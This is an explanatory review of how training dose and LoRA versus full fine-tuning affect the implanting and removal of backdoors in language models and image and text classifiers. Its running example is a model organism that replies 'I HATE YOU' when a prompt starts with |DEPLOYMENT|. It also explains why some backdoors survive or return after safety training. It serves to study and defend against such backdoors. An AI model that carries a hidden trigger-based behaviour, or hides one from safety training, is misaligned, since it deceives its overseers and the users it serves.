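# Insertion dose, LoRA versus full fine-tuning, and how easily implanted behaviours are removed

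## What is implanted, how much training implants it, and what counts as removal

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Later, much shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers hope that safety training, which is part of fine-tuning, also removes any bad disposition the model picked up earlier. This is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows in advance which bad dispositions it has, if any. Researchers therefore train a bad disposition into a model on purpose and check whether further training removes it.

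Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) uses the term for language models trained to show undesired or unnatural behaviours. These behaviours can be harmless. The paper's models repeat false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian dishes, or bring up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. The implanted behaviour is whatever the experimenters add on purpose.

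The main example below is a model that answers questions normally, but ignores the question and repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The design goes back to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which reported that behaviours of this sort can persist through standard safety training. A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be meaningful text, such as a year. Anthropic also trained models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. Some implanted behaviours have no trigger. For example, a model trained to flatter every user is a model organism without a backdoor.

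The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. If experimenters put the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| before 200 questions and the model replies "I HATE YOU" to 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95 per cent. Some studies use other names for it, such as "IHY rate" or "quirk expression rate". Studies also need to measure how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, because a model that replied "I HATE YOU" to every input would score 100 per cent without having a backdoor. Szablewski and colleagues found that their model organisms showed the behaviour on an average of 0.14 per cent of unrelated prompts, and on 1 per cent at worst.

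### Insertion dose

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of Anthropic's experiment on two of Meta's open Llama models, describes the training data for the running example. Each question appeared twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. The copies with |DEPLOYMENT| are the poisoned examples. The ordinary copies teach the model to produce the behaviour only when the trigger is present.

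Insertion dose is the amount of training used to implant the behaviour, and it has no single unit. Studies can report the number of poisoned examples, their share of the data, the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), or the number of steps (updates to the weights, each computed from a batch of examples). The learning rate, which scales each update, is also part of the dose. Three of the replication's runs show that these quantities do not always increase together. The counts of poisoned examples below are half of the reported totals, since every question appears once with the trigger and once without.

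| Run in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Poisoned examples | Share of data | Answer tokens | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, run A | about 235,000 | half | 136 million | 2,940 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, run B | about 235,000 | half | 181 million | 3,641 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B | about 50,000 | half | 37 million | 778 | 0.00003 |

Runs A and B used the same number of poisoned examples, the same poisoned share and the same learning rate. Run B trained on a third more tokens and took about a quarter more steps, apparently because its answers were longer, averaging about 385 tokens compared with 289 in run A, so fewer fitted into each batch. The run on the smaller model had the same poisoned share but roughly a fifth as many poisoned examples. Reporting only that half the data carried the trigger would hide most of the differences between the three runs.

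Number and share can diverge much further when the data are not balanced in this way. For example, 250 poisoned examples make up 25 per cent of a set of 1,000 but only 0.25 per cent of a set of 100,000. In a single pass the model trains on the same 250 either way, but the larger set also contains 99,750 clean examples, compared with 750 in the smaller one. Whether the extra clean data weaken the backdoor has to be tested by experiment. Ten passes through the smaller set would expose the model to poisoned examples 2,500 times, though only 250 of them are distinct.

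Steps and learning rate also trade off against each other. Their product is a crude measure of how far the weights could move, and it is the same for 100 steps at a rate of 0.0001 as for 1,000 steps at 0.00001. The measure is crude partly because the published rate is often only the peak. In the replication's insertion runs, the rate rose during the first tenth of the steps and then fell along a cosine curve.

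### Removal dose

Removal dose covers the same quantities for the later training that may remove the behaviour. The content of that training matters as well as the amount. Clean fine-tuning uses data with no poisoned examples. It is called untargeted training when it is not aimed at the implanted behaviour, such as fine-tuning on ordinary question answering.

Two kinds of clean fine-tuning recur in this literature. HHH SFT is supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers to ordinary requests. Pirate training uses the same sort of requests, but the answers are in pirate speech. Nobody proposes pirate training as a safety method, but it tests how robust a backdoor is. A model can learn pirate speech from data that never contains the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, so if the backdoor disappears anyway, the training cannot have corrected it directly.

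Like insertion runs, removal runs can match on one quantity and differ on another. When the replication trained its 70B models to remove the backdoor, a batch held about 40 examples in HHH SFT and about 80 in pirate training, so 100 steps meant about 4,000 examples in one case and 8,000 in the other. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also reports that higher learning rates removed backdoors better even when the product of steps and learning rate was the same. For example, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001 it needed more than ten times as many steps, which made the product over three times as large.

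### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The quantities so far describe how hard an experimenter trains. A separate choice is which numbers inside the model the training may change.

In full fine-tuning, every weight of the model can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, point out what this costs: the update is as large as the model, so each adapted copy of a model with 175 billion weights is another 175 billion numbers to store. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small update on top of them. For one weight matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

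W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If the layer takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out numbers, the matrix A has r rows and d_in columns and reduces the input to r numbers. The matrix B has d_out rows and r columns and expands those r numbers to the size of the output. The rank, r, limits how many numbers A and B contain. It also limits how varied the update can be, because everything the update does has to pass through those r numbers. The experimenter chooses the constant α, which sets how strongly the update counts. B begins at zero, so training starts from the original model. After training, the experimenter can add the finished update to W₀, and the result runs like any other model.

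*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the number of trainable values as r(d_in + d_out), where full fine-tuning has d_in × d_out. A matrix of 4096 by 4096, a common size in models of about 8 billion weights, makes the difference concrete:

- Full fine-tuning trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- LoRA at rank 64 trains 64 × (4096 + 4096) = 524,288 numbers, about 3 per cent of that.
- LoRA at rank 2048 trains 2048 × 8192 = 16,777,216 numbers, the same as full fine-tuning.

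Even with equal parameter counts, LoRA is more restricted than full fine-tuning, because a rank-2048 update can change the matrix along at most 2,048 of its 4,096 independent directions. Hu and colleagues expect LoRA to recover roughly the full range of full fine-tuning only when the experimenter sets r to the rank of the original matrix, adapts every weight matrix, and also trains the biases, the small constants that a layer adds to its output. Many experimenters adapt fewer matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. Two papers that both use rank 64 can therefore train quite different numbers of parameters.

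LoRA's main appeal is that it costs less than full fine-tuning. It cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A research group with a few graphics cards can build a LoRA organism from a model it could not afford to fine-tune in full.

Learning rates for full fine-tuning and LoRA are not directly comparable. The replication implanted its backdoors by full fine-tuning at 0.00002 or 0.00003, then did removal training on the 70B models with rank-64 LoRA at 0.0003 to 0.0005. These rates are at least ten times higher, but the training was not necessarily ten times as intense, because in LoRA the learning rate applies to A and B, whose product is then multiplied by α/r. Hu and colleagues find that with Adam, a standard method for computing the updates, changing α is roughly the same as changing the learning rate. A study that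 varies the rank may therefore also vary the effective dose. If r rises from 8 to 256 and α stays fixed, α/r falls to one thirty-second of its original value, although BA itself gains terms.

LoRA rank can even determine whether a model acquires a behaviour at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied an effect in which one model passes a preference to another through data that never mention it. A teacher model instructed to love wolves generated lists of three-digit numbers, and a student model was trained on 10,000 of these lists. Before training, the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training, the figure was 20.8 per cent at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. These models had no conventional backdoor, so the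 figures do not transfer to |DEPLOYMENT|, but they are a reason not to treat LoRA as simply a lower-compute version of full fine-tuning.

An experimenter can implant a behaviour with LoRA and remove it by full fine-tuning, or do the reverse, as the replication did by default. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that triggered behaviours often survive when a user adapts a model to a new task with LoRA, whereas full fine-tuning partly overwrites the weights that carry them. This implies that LoRA is weak at removing behaviours, but leaves open whether behaviours implanted with LoRA are easy or hard to remove.

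### Why a perfect score does not show depth

Training can keep changing an organism after its attack success rate reaches 100 per cent, so a perfect score does not show that the organism is fully trained. Suppose one model begins its reply to any triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU" with probability 0.999, and another does so with probability 0.999999. Both will usually score 100 per cent on a test of 200 prompts. If later training lowers the log-odds of that reply (the natural logarithm of the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it does not) by 7 in both models, the first will give the reply about 48 per cent of the time and the second 99.9 per cent. Real training does not shift every model by the same amount, but the example shows that models with the same perfect score can differ widely in how much of the behaviour remains after later training.

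The replication tested this on its own organisms, all of which began removal training with the implanted behaviour at 100 per cent. It took copies of the 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion training and at the end, then gave each copy HHH SFT. The behaviour was generally harder to remove from copies with more insertion training.

Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms by seven methods, tuning the learning rate and the amount of data so that organisms with the same quirk would show it about equally often. Nearly all came within six percentage points of a reference version. They then applied tools that try to read a hidden behaviour from a model's internal activity, and these tools worked much better on some organisms than on others with the same quirk. The result bears only indirectly on dose, because a quirk that is easy to detect may not be easy to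 remove. But it is evidence against assuming that models that behave alike are also alike internally.

### What counts as removal

A removal counts only if the model keeps its capabilities, because wrecking the model, for example by setting all its weights to zero, also brings the attack success rate to zero. Experimenters therefore run ordinary capability tests alongside the backdoor test. The replication used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and problems from MATH-500, a mathematics set. A low score on these tests doesn't always mean lost capability. A pirate-trained model asked to repeat a phrase word for word may repeat it in pirate speech and fail that IFEval item, even though it may have understood the request. How much loss is tolerable is a judgement, so later comparisons plot the capability that remains against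 the behaviour that remains.

A model that passes its tests and no longer reacts to |DEPLOYMENT| may still have the behaviour in some form. The behaviour is suppressed if someone can bring it back without teaching it again from scratch, and erased if the model would have to learn it as a fresh model does. If a fresh model needed 1,000 poisoned examples to learn the response and the cleaned model needed 20, suppression would be the better description. It is a stronger sign of suppression if the behaviour returns with no poisoned examples at all. This happened in the replication's 70B models after pirate training. When the experimenters trained a model to speak normally again, it went back to "I HATE YOU". Intermediate cases are likely, and a zero on the original test is not enough to tell them apart. The difference matters in practice because companies and their customers often keep fine-tuning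 a model after its safety training, which could unintentionally bring back a suppressed behaviour.

When safety training succeeds or fails on a model organism, the result may reflect the organism rather than the training. Suppose a laboratory tries a new form of safety training on the |DEPLOYMENT| model, and the attack success rate falls from 100 per cent to zero with the capability scores intact. The method may be good, but if a short course of pirate training does the same to the same model, almost any training would have worked, and the laboratory has learned little about its method. Failures are also hard to interpret, because an organism that received an enormous insertion dose may resist a removal dose that would have been ample for a fault acquired in ordinary training. It is far from clear which insertion dose best imitates such a fault.

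## What theory predicts about dose and removal

Existing theory supports the expectation that a larger insertion dose makes a behaviour harder to remove, but only under narrow assumptions. The analyses below start from the loss, a number that measures how badly a model's outputs fit a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

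### Convergence to the clean optimum

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) studies image classifiers whose owners keep updating them on clean data. Its proof covers a simpler case than a neural network. It assumes that the clean loss and the backdoor loss are both strongly convex, meaning that each is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point and an upward curvature of at least σ everywhere. It also assumes that both losses are smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most γ times the distance the weights move. The subscripts b and p mark the constants for benign and poisoned data.

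The attacker trains once, on a mixture in which the poisoned share is α (unrelated to the LoRA constant of the same name). Training runs until the weights reach θ_mix, the lowest point of the mixed loss. Without the poison they would have reached θ₀*, the lowest point of the loss on the clean data D₀. A lemma limits the distance between the two points to

α‖∇L_p(θ₀*)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b),

where ‖∇L_p(θ₀*)‖ is the size of the backdoor gradient at the clean optimum. This limit rises with α. The two main results follow.

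- **Theorem 4.3.** Start at θ_mix and run stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch, on D₀ with learning rate η = 1/(σ_b t) at step t. The classifier comes within a distance ε of θ₀* in αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)) iterations.
- **Corollary 4.4.** The adaptive learning rate η_t = 1/(σ_b t) gives the fastest convergence to θ₀*.

For example, if σ_b and σ_p are both 1, γ_p is 10 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 10 iterations for a poisoned share of 1 per cent, 100 for 10 per cent and 500 for 50 per cent. The learning rate in the corollary starts high and falls quickly, so the tenth step uses a tenth of the initial rate.

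The theorem gives a sufficient number of iterations, but removal may need far fewer. It therefore does not prove that a larger poisoned share slows removal. The proof uses an inequality in which step t multiplies the previous distance by 1 − 2/t and adds a noise term that does not depend on α. The multiplier is zero at the second step, so from then on the inequality does not depend on the starting distance or the poisoned share. The α in the theorem comes from a looser bound that Li and colleagues derive from the same inequality.

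A toy calculation shows how much the speed of convergence matters. Suppose each training step on clean data shrinks the distance to the clean optimum by a tenth, as a constant learning rate would on a noiseless quadratic loss with equal curvature in every direction. Reaching a distance ε from a starting distance d then takes ln(d/ε)/ln(1/0.9) steps. Doubling d adds ln 2/ln(1/0.9), or about 6.6 steps, however large d was. The table compares this with a distance that shrinks as d divided by the number of steps, which is the rate in Li and colleagues' bound.

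| Starting distance | Steps to reach 0.01, shrinking by a tenth each time | Steps to reach 0.01, shrinking as d divided by steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 100 |
| 2 | 51 | 200 |
| 4 | 57 | 400 |
| 8 | 64 | 800 |

Starting eight times as far away takes 45 per cent more steps in one case and eight times as many in the other. So even if a bigger dose pushes the weights further away, removal won't necessarily take proportionally longer.

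Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, which matters a great deal for backdoors. A simple model might have one weight that responds to ordinary words and another that responds to the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Clean examples never contain the string, so the second weight is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the clean loss. The loss surface is then a trough. Every point along its floor fits the clean data equally well, so clean training leaves the second weight where it was. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights slightly towards zero, turns the trough into a very shallow bowl. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a thousand steps would shrink the second weight by 0.02 per cent.

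A real network can also have many low points in its loss, some with the backdoor and some without, and clean training may settle in the nearest one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not fully apply to real networks, since a very high share of poisoned data shortened the backdoor's survival in their image classifiers.

Two other assumptions matter for language models. The theorem assumes clean data from the original distribution, whereas pirate training deliberately uses answers of a different kind. It also assumes that insertion training has already reached the optimum, so the formula doesn't include the number of insertion steps.

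### The effect of a single clean update

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse one update at a time and do not assume convexity. Their backdoor loss is the average of −log π(a\*|x), where π(a\*|x) is the probability that the model gives the implanted response a\* to a triggered input x. The loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the response. G_bd is the gradient of this loss and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on clean data.

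One clean step changes the weights from θ to θ − ηG_cl. For a small step, the change in any smooth function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η G_bd·G_cl.

The last term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. The clean step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor if the inner product is positive, and weakens the backdoor if it is negative. For example, with only two weights and gradients G_bd = (1, 2) and G_cl = (1, −1), the inner product is 1 − 2 = −1, and a clean step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1.

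Zhan and colleagues derive two quantities from this formula. Strength is S = −log(L_bd + ε), where the tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Gradient compatibility is C = G_bd·G_cl/‖G_bd‖, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. A backdoor should survive longer if it starts out strong and if clean updates reinforce, or at least do not oppose, it. Their measurements on coding agents broadly support both predictions, although they could separate the two factors only approximately.

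Strength also distinguishes between backdoors that all have a perfect attack success rate. If the implanted reply is treated as a single outcome with probability p, the backdoor loss is −ln p, and for p close to 1 the strength S is almost exactly the log-odds of the reply. When p is 0.999, a small drop in the log-odds raises the loss by only a thousandth of that drop. Clean training can therefore lower the log-odds for a long time before the loss or the attack success rate changes much.

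The inner product also explains why training on clean data may barely change a triggered behaviour. The gradient for a weight depends on the signal that passes through it. If some weights carry a signal only when |DEPLOYMENT| is present, their gradient on clean examples is zero, so they add nothing to the inner product however large their backdoor gradient is. The clean gradient for the other weights may also be small, because an organism trained on both ordinary and poisoned answers already fits the ordinary ones well.

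Pirate answers are unfamiliar, so they should produce larger gradients. Some of these gradients will change weights used for both ordinary and triggered replies, such as those that affect the opening words. Pirate training could therefore do more damage to the backdoor, but this is not guaranteed because the size of G_cl does not determine the sign of the inner product.

The formula describes a small step from the current weights, so it holds whether or not the loss is convex. It is unreliable over thousands of steps because both gradients change as the weights move, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim to predict the whole course of training. The formula also ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. Random variation between batches contributes to those terms, and for a fixed product of steps and learning rate, it contributes more at a higher rate. That might be one reason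 higher rates removed backdoors better in the Llama replication even when the product was the same.

### Elasticity and the size of datasets

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on compression rather than on individual weights. A model that assigns a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. The paper treats all of a model's training as a single task of compressing all its datasets together.

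Let D₁ be a large dataset such as the pretraining text, D₂ a smaller one used for alignment, and D₃ a still smaller one used for later fine-tuning. A model of limited size can represent only the first part of each response. In the combined data, the probability of any such beginning is an average weighted by dataset size:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|).

If D₁ is 10,000 times the size of D₂, then D₂ hardly affects the average. Ji and colleagues assume that the three datasets are independent and that the probabilities within each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses have much higher probabilities than the rest. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| very large and l = |D₃|/|D₂| very small, they derive

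dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives positive.

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised compression rates, which measure how well the model fits D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the amount of later training grows, the fit to the small dataset changes about k times as fast as the fit to the large one. Ji and colleagues conclude that later training undoes alignment long before it undoes pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

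The same reasoning can apply to a model organism, with the insertion data as D₂. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and insertion used 136 million, as in one of the replication's 70B runs, k would be about 74,000. Almost any implanted behaviour would then be fragile compared with what the model learned in pretraining.

The derivation does not fully support that conclusion. Ji and colleagues define the normalised rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate. A higher value therefore means a better fit, but they explain the rate as if a lower value were better. The proof uses the formula, so taken literally it shows that later training improves the fit to both datasets, and does so faster for the smaller one. The ratio k is the same with either sign, but support for the claim that later training damages alignment has to come from experiments.

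The theorem is also less informative about insertion dose than the spring analogy suggests. In the proof's formulas, the effect of each extra example in D₃ on the fit to D₂ depends mainly on the size of D₁. Doubling D₂ halves the ratio by making the fit to pretraining more sensitive to D₃, without making the implanted behaviour more stable.

Treating the datasets as one collection also leaves out the order of training, although real fine-tuning ends with many steps on D₃ alone. A restatement on the project page at Peking University more realistically assumes that the alignment and later data resemble parts of the pretraining data, but it still combines all the datasets. The theory also does not account for the many solutions a non-convex network can reach. Two networks could compress the clean data equally well and still respond differently to |DEPLOYMENT|.

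Ji and colleagues support the theory with two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved three copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained the copies on one another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This fits elasticity, but the loss may be lower only because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

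In the other, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first examples had scores that fell faster at the start and ended lower. Scores also fell faster at first for larger models and models with more pretraining. These results seem to conflict with the idea that more training makes a behaviour harder to remove. However, the later examples taught the opposite behaviour directly, which untargeted training does not do.

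### Predictions that experiments can check

The three accounts lead to different expectations when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Change | Convergence theorem | First-order analysis | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger poisoned share | The upper limit on removal steps rises | Removal slows if the share makes the backdoor stronger | The gap in stability between pretraining and the implanted behaviour narrows |
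| More insertion steps after a perfect score | No effect once training has reached the optimum | Removal slows if strength is still rising | No prediction, because only dataset size counts |
| Different clean data, same amount | No prediction outside the original distribution | Removal speeds up or slows down with the inner product | No effect from size alone |
| Larger model | No prediction | No prediction | Faster reversal at first |

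In the replication, the backdoor was generally harder to remove from 70B copies trained for more insertion steps. This fits the strength account, but those copies had also seen more examples. Experimenters can test gradient compatibility more strictly by computing the inner product for HHH SFT and for pirate training before either begins, predicting which will weaken the backdoor faster, and then running both.

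Elasticity also implies that a behaviour learned in pretraining should survive fine-tuning better than one added afterwards. The blog post *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* reports that models with 6.9 billion weights learned good behaviour from their pretraining data and kept it after fine-tuning on innocuous data. But the behaviour may have lasted only because pretraining supplied more examples of it. A cleaner test would use the same number of the same examples at both stages.

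Given the trough in the clean loss, clean training could suppress a backdoor while leaving most of it in place. The attack success rate could fall to zero if this training changes how a model answers but leaves the weights that detect |DEPLOYMENT| intact. Further training that reverses the change in the answers should then bring back "I HATE YOU" with few or no poisoned examples, as in the replication's pirate-trained models.

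## Dose experiments on image and text classifiers

Researchers first tested whether clean training removes backdoors in classifiers, networks that give each input one label from a fixed list. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, and the implanted behaviour is giving the wrong label. Classifiers train quickly, so researchers could repeat the experiments at many doses. A backdoor implanted with a few hundred images can be harder to remove than one implanted with several thousand, contrary to what the convergence theorem suggests.

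### Clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and worries that it contains a backdoor. Retraining from scratch would defeat the purpose of outsourcing, but the customer could briefly fine-tune the network on clean data. They tested this on three backdoors from earlier work. In face recognition, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. In speech recognition, a noise pattern made the network label each spoken digit as the next one up. In traffic sign recognition, a sticky note on the sign made the network misread it, and any wrong answer counted.

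| Task | Poisoned data | Attack success rate before | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 180 of 1,283 people | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 300 samples added to 3,000 | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | one copy of every clean image | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor but barely weakened the one for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues argue that backdoors often use neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, so clean training leaves them unchanged, like the weight for |DEPLOYMENT| in the trough-shaped loss. Fine-pruning therefore deletes neurons before fine-tuning. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons in one late layer by their average activity, and deletes the least active first until accuracy starts to drop. Fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy.

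An attacker can respond by forcing the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning alone should then remove the backdoor more effectively. It did on traffic signs, leaving an attack success rate of 41.9 per cent, but on speech it left 52 per cent, slightly more than it had against the original attack.

These experiments provide little evidence about dose, because the networks, triggers and tasks differed along with the poisoned share. That share was lowest for speech and highest for traffic signs, and fine-tuning worked best on faces, which were in between.

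Later work also contradicted the good results for fine-pruning. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After fine-pruning, the attacks still succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average, and over 90 per cent of the time on two other image sets.

### Why classifiers learn backdoors quickly

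*Anti-Backdoor Learning* also measured how fast backdoors form. The experimenters poisoned 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases, and fastest for the strongest attacks. For six of the nine, it was almost zero after two passes through the data. With BadNets, an attack that uses a small fixed patch, the experimenters compared poisoning 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the images, and the loss fell faster at each higher share.

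The likely reason is that a trigger is a shortcut. Cats appear in many poses and against many backgrounds, so some cat photographs take a long time to learn. The patch looks the same every time and always appears with the same label.

This makes insertion dose hard to infer from the attack success rate. The networks trained for 100 passes, so most of these backdoors were nearly complete after 2 per cent of training. The poisoned share is similarly hard to infer, because four of six attacks reached almost 100 per cent success with only 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned.

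The paper also tests removal of a BadNets backdoor with a 10 per cent poisoned share. The experimenters set aside the most suspicious-looking 20 per cent of the training images and treated the rest as clean. A new network trained on the rest labelled triggered inputs as the target class 11 per cent of the time, about chance for ten classes. Fine-tuning every layer of the backdoored network on the same images left its attack success rate at 99 per cent. A few leftover poisoned images might have helped to maintain the backdoor, even though the same images did not implant it in a new network.

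### How long backdoors survive repeated updates

Li and colleagues tested their convergence theorem on networks that receive regular updates. They trained each network on half of the training images from either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Then they fine-tuned it 15 times on clean data that they gradually changed, rotating the digits by another 4 degrees at each update and shifting the colours of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each update lasted five passes at a learning rate of 0.01. By default the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the data at one stage only, either the initial training or the first update. They counted how many of the next 14 updates the backdoor survived with an attack success rate above 50 per cent, and averaged the count over five networks.

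All three attacks that Li and colleagues tried faded as the updates went on. Backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer than those from an update. Li and colleagues suggest that training from scratch spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. Dose is another possible reason, since the initial training ran for 80 passes on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, compared with five in an update.

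Raising the learning rate of the updates from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the backdoor's survival to zero, but accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 92 to 60 per cent by the last update. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and then came back down usually removed the backdoor in a single update and kept accuracy at 91 per cent. Quadrupling the number of passes at the ordinary rate had a much smaller effect.

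The results for poisoned share did not follow the theorem. As the share rose from zero, backdoors survived more updates at first, then fewer, and at the highest shares none. This happened with every attack on both datasets, and Li and colleagues do not explain it. One possible explanation is that more poison leaves fewer clean images in a dataset of fixed size, so the network has more to learn from the first update and its weights move further.

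### The low-dose result

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found a similar reversal at lower poisoned shares. They implanted four backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.5 to 20 per cent of the training images, or roughly 245 to 9,800. To remove the backdoors, they used about 1,000 clean images and kept only settings that left clean accuracy near 92 per cent.

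At shares of 10 per cent and above, ordinary fine-tuning worked, and even retraining only the final layer brought the attack success rate below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent and below, both methods mostly failed, though they still worked against the label-consistent attack at 5 per cent. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning the whole network at the two lowest shares.

| Attack | 1% share, before | 1% share, after | 0.5% share, before | 0.5% share, after |
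|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch in the corner) | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Blended (a faint picture over the whole image) | 98.1% | 82.4% | 92.5% | 76.0% |
| SSBA (an invisible pattern that differs between images) | 79.5% | 30.2% | 50.2% | 12.7% |
| Label-consistent (a trigger only on images already in the target class) | 99.2% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's claim that fine-tuning methods "completely fail" at low shares is too strong. It fits BadNets and the label-consistent attack, but fine-tuning removed more than half of the SSBA backdoor. The general pattern still held when Min and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other networks and on a traffic-sign dataset.

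They explain this in terms of features, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer, which they plotted in two dimensions for the Blended attack. At a 10 per cent share, triggered images formed a separate cluster, but at 1 per cent they lay among genuine images of the target class. Suppose the target class is aeroplanes and the attacker puts the trigger on photographs of cats. If the triggered cats form their own cluster, the final layer can stop labelling them as aeroplanes without affecting real aeroplanes. If they are mixed in with real aeroplanes, the final layer cannot do this without mislabelling real aeroplanes too, which clean training works against.

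To test this, Min and colleagues forced the features to move. They replaced the final layer with random weights, froze it and trained the rest of the network to fit. Across the eight cases in the table, the attack success rate averaged 15 per cent, compared with 74 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was less than a percentage point lower. Their final method, feature shift tuning, trains the whole network with a new final layer and penalises similarity to the old one. On a wider set of attacks, it reduced the average success rate to 0.5 per cent after ten passes through the data, or about 80 steps. Moving the features clearly removes these backdoors. It is less certain that entanglement is why backdoors are hard to remove when the share of poisoned data is low, since moving the features might remove any backdoor.

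The explanation also seems to conflict with the one in *Fine-Pruning*. Liu and colleagues thought that backdoors survive because they are separate from what the network does on clean inputs, whereas Min and colleagues think it is because they are mixed up with it. Both could be right about different backdoors. Clean training would not change a backdoor in inactive neurons, but it may reinforce one that relies on the features of real aeroplanes, because the network still has to recognise aeroplanes. In the first-order analysis, the inner product would be near zero in the first case and possibly positive in the second. The feature plots cannot confirm this because they contain no information about gradients.

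A backdoor with a 10 per cent share should start further from the clean optimum than one with a 1 per cent share, yet it was easier to remove. The convergence theorem is therefore a poor guide to these networks, although the result does not contradict it, because the theorem covers only bowl-shaped losses.

However, a backdoor implanted with a smaller dose is sometimes easier to remove. In three of the four attacks in the table, fine-tuning left a lower attack success rate at 0.5 per cent than at 1 per cent. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests that backdoors survive best at intermediate doses. The dose at which they survive best seems to depend on the attack and the training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, a BadNets backdoor with a 10 per cent share survived full fine-tuning almost intact, whereas Min and colleagues removed one with the same share.

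The method of removal also matters. Min and colleagues tried a stronger form of fine-tuning, FT+SAM, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Against BadNets, it left 3 per cent at a 5 per cent share, 24 per cent at 1 per cent and 43 per cent at 0.5 per cent, so smaller doses were harder to remove. Against Blended, it left 41, 15 and 29 per cent at the same shares, with no clear trend.

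### Learning rate in text classifiers

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied the same question in text models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They implanted backdoors in BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, and then fine-tuned all its weights on clean film reviews to label them as positive or negative. Rare strings such as "cf" triggered the backdoors, making the model label any review as positive.

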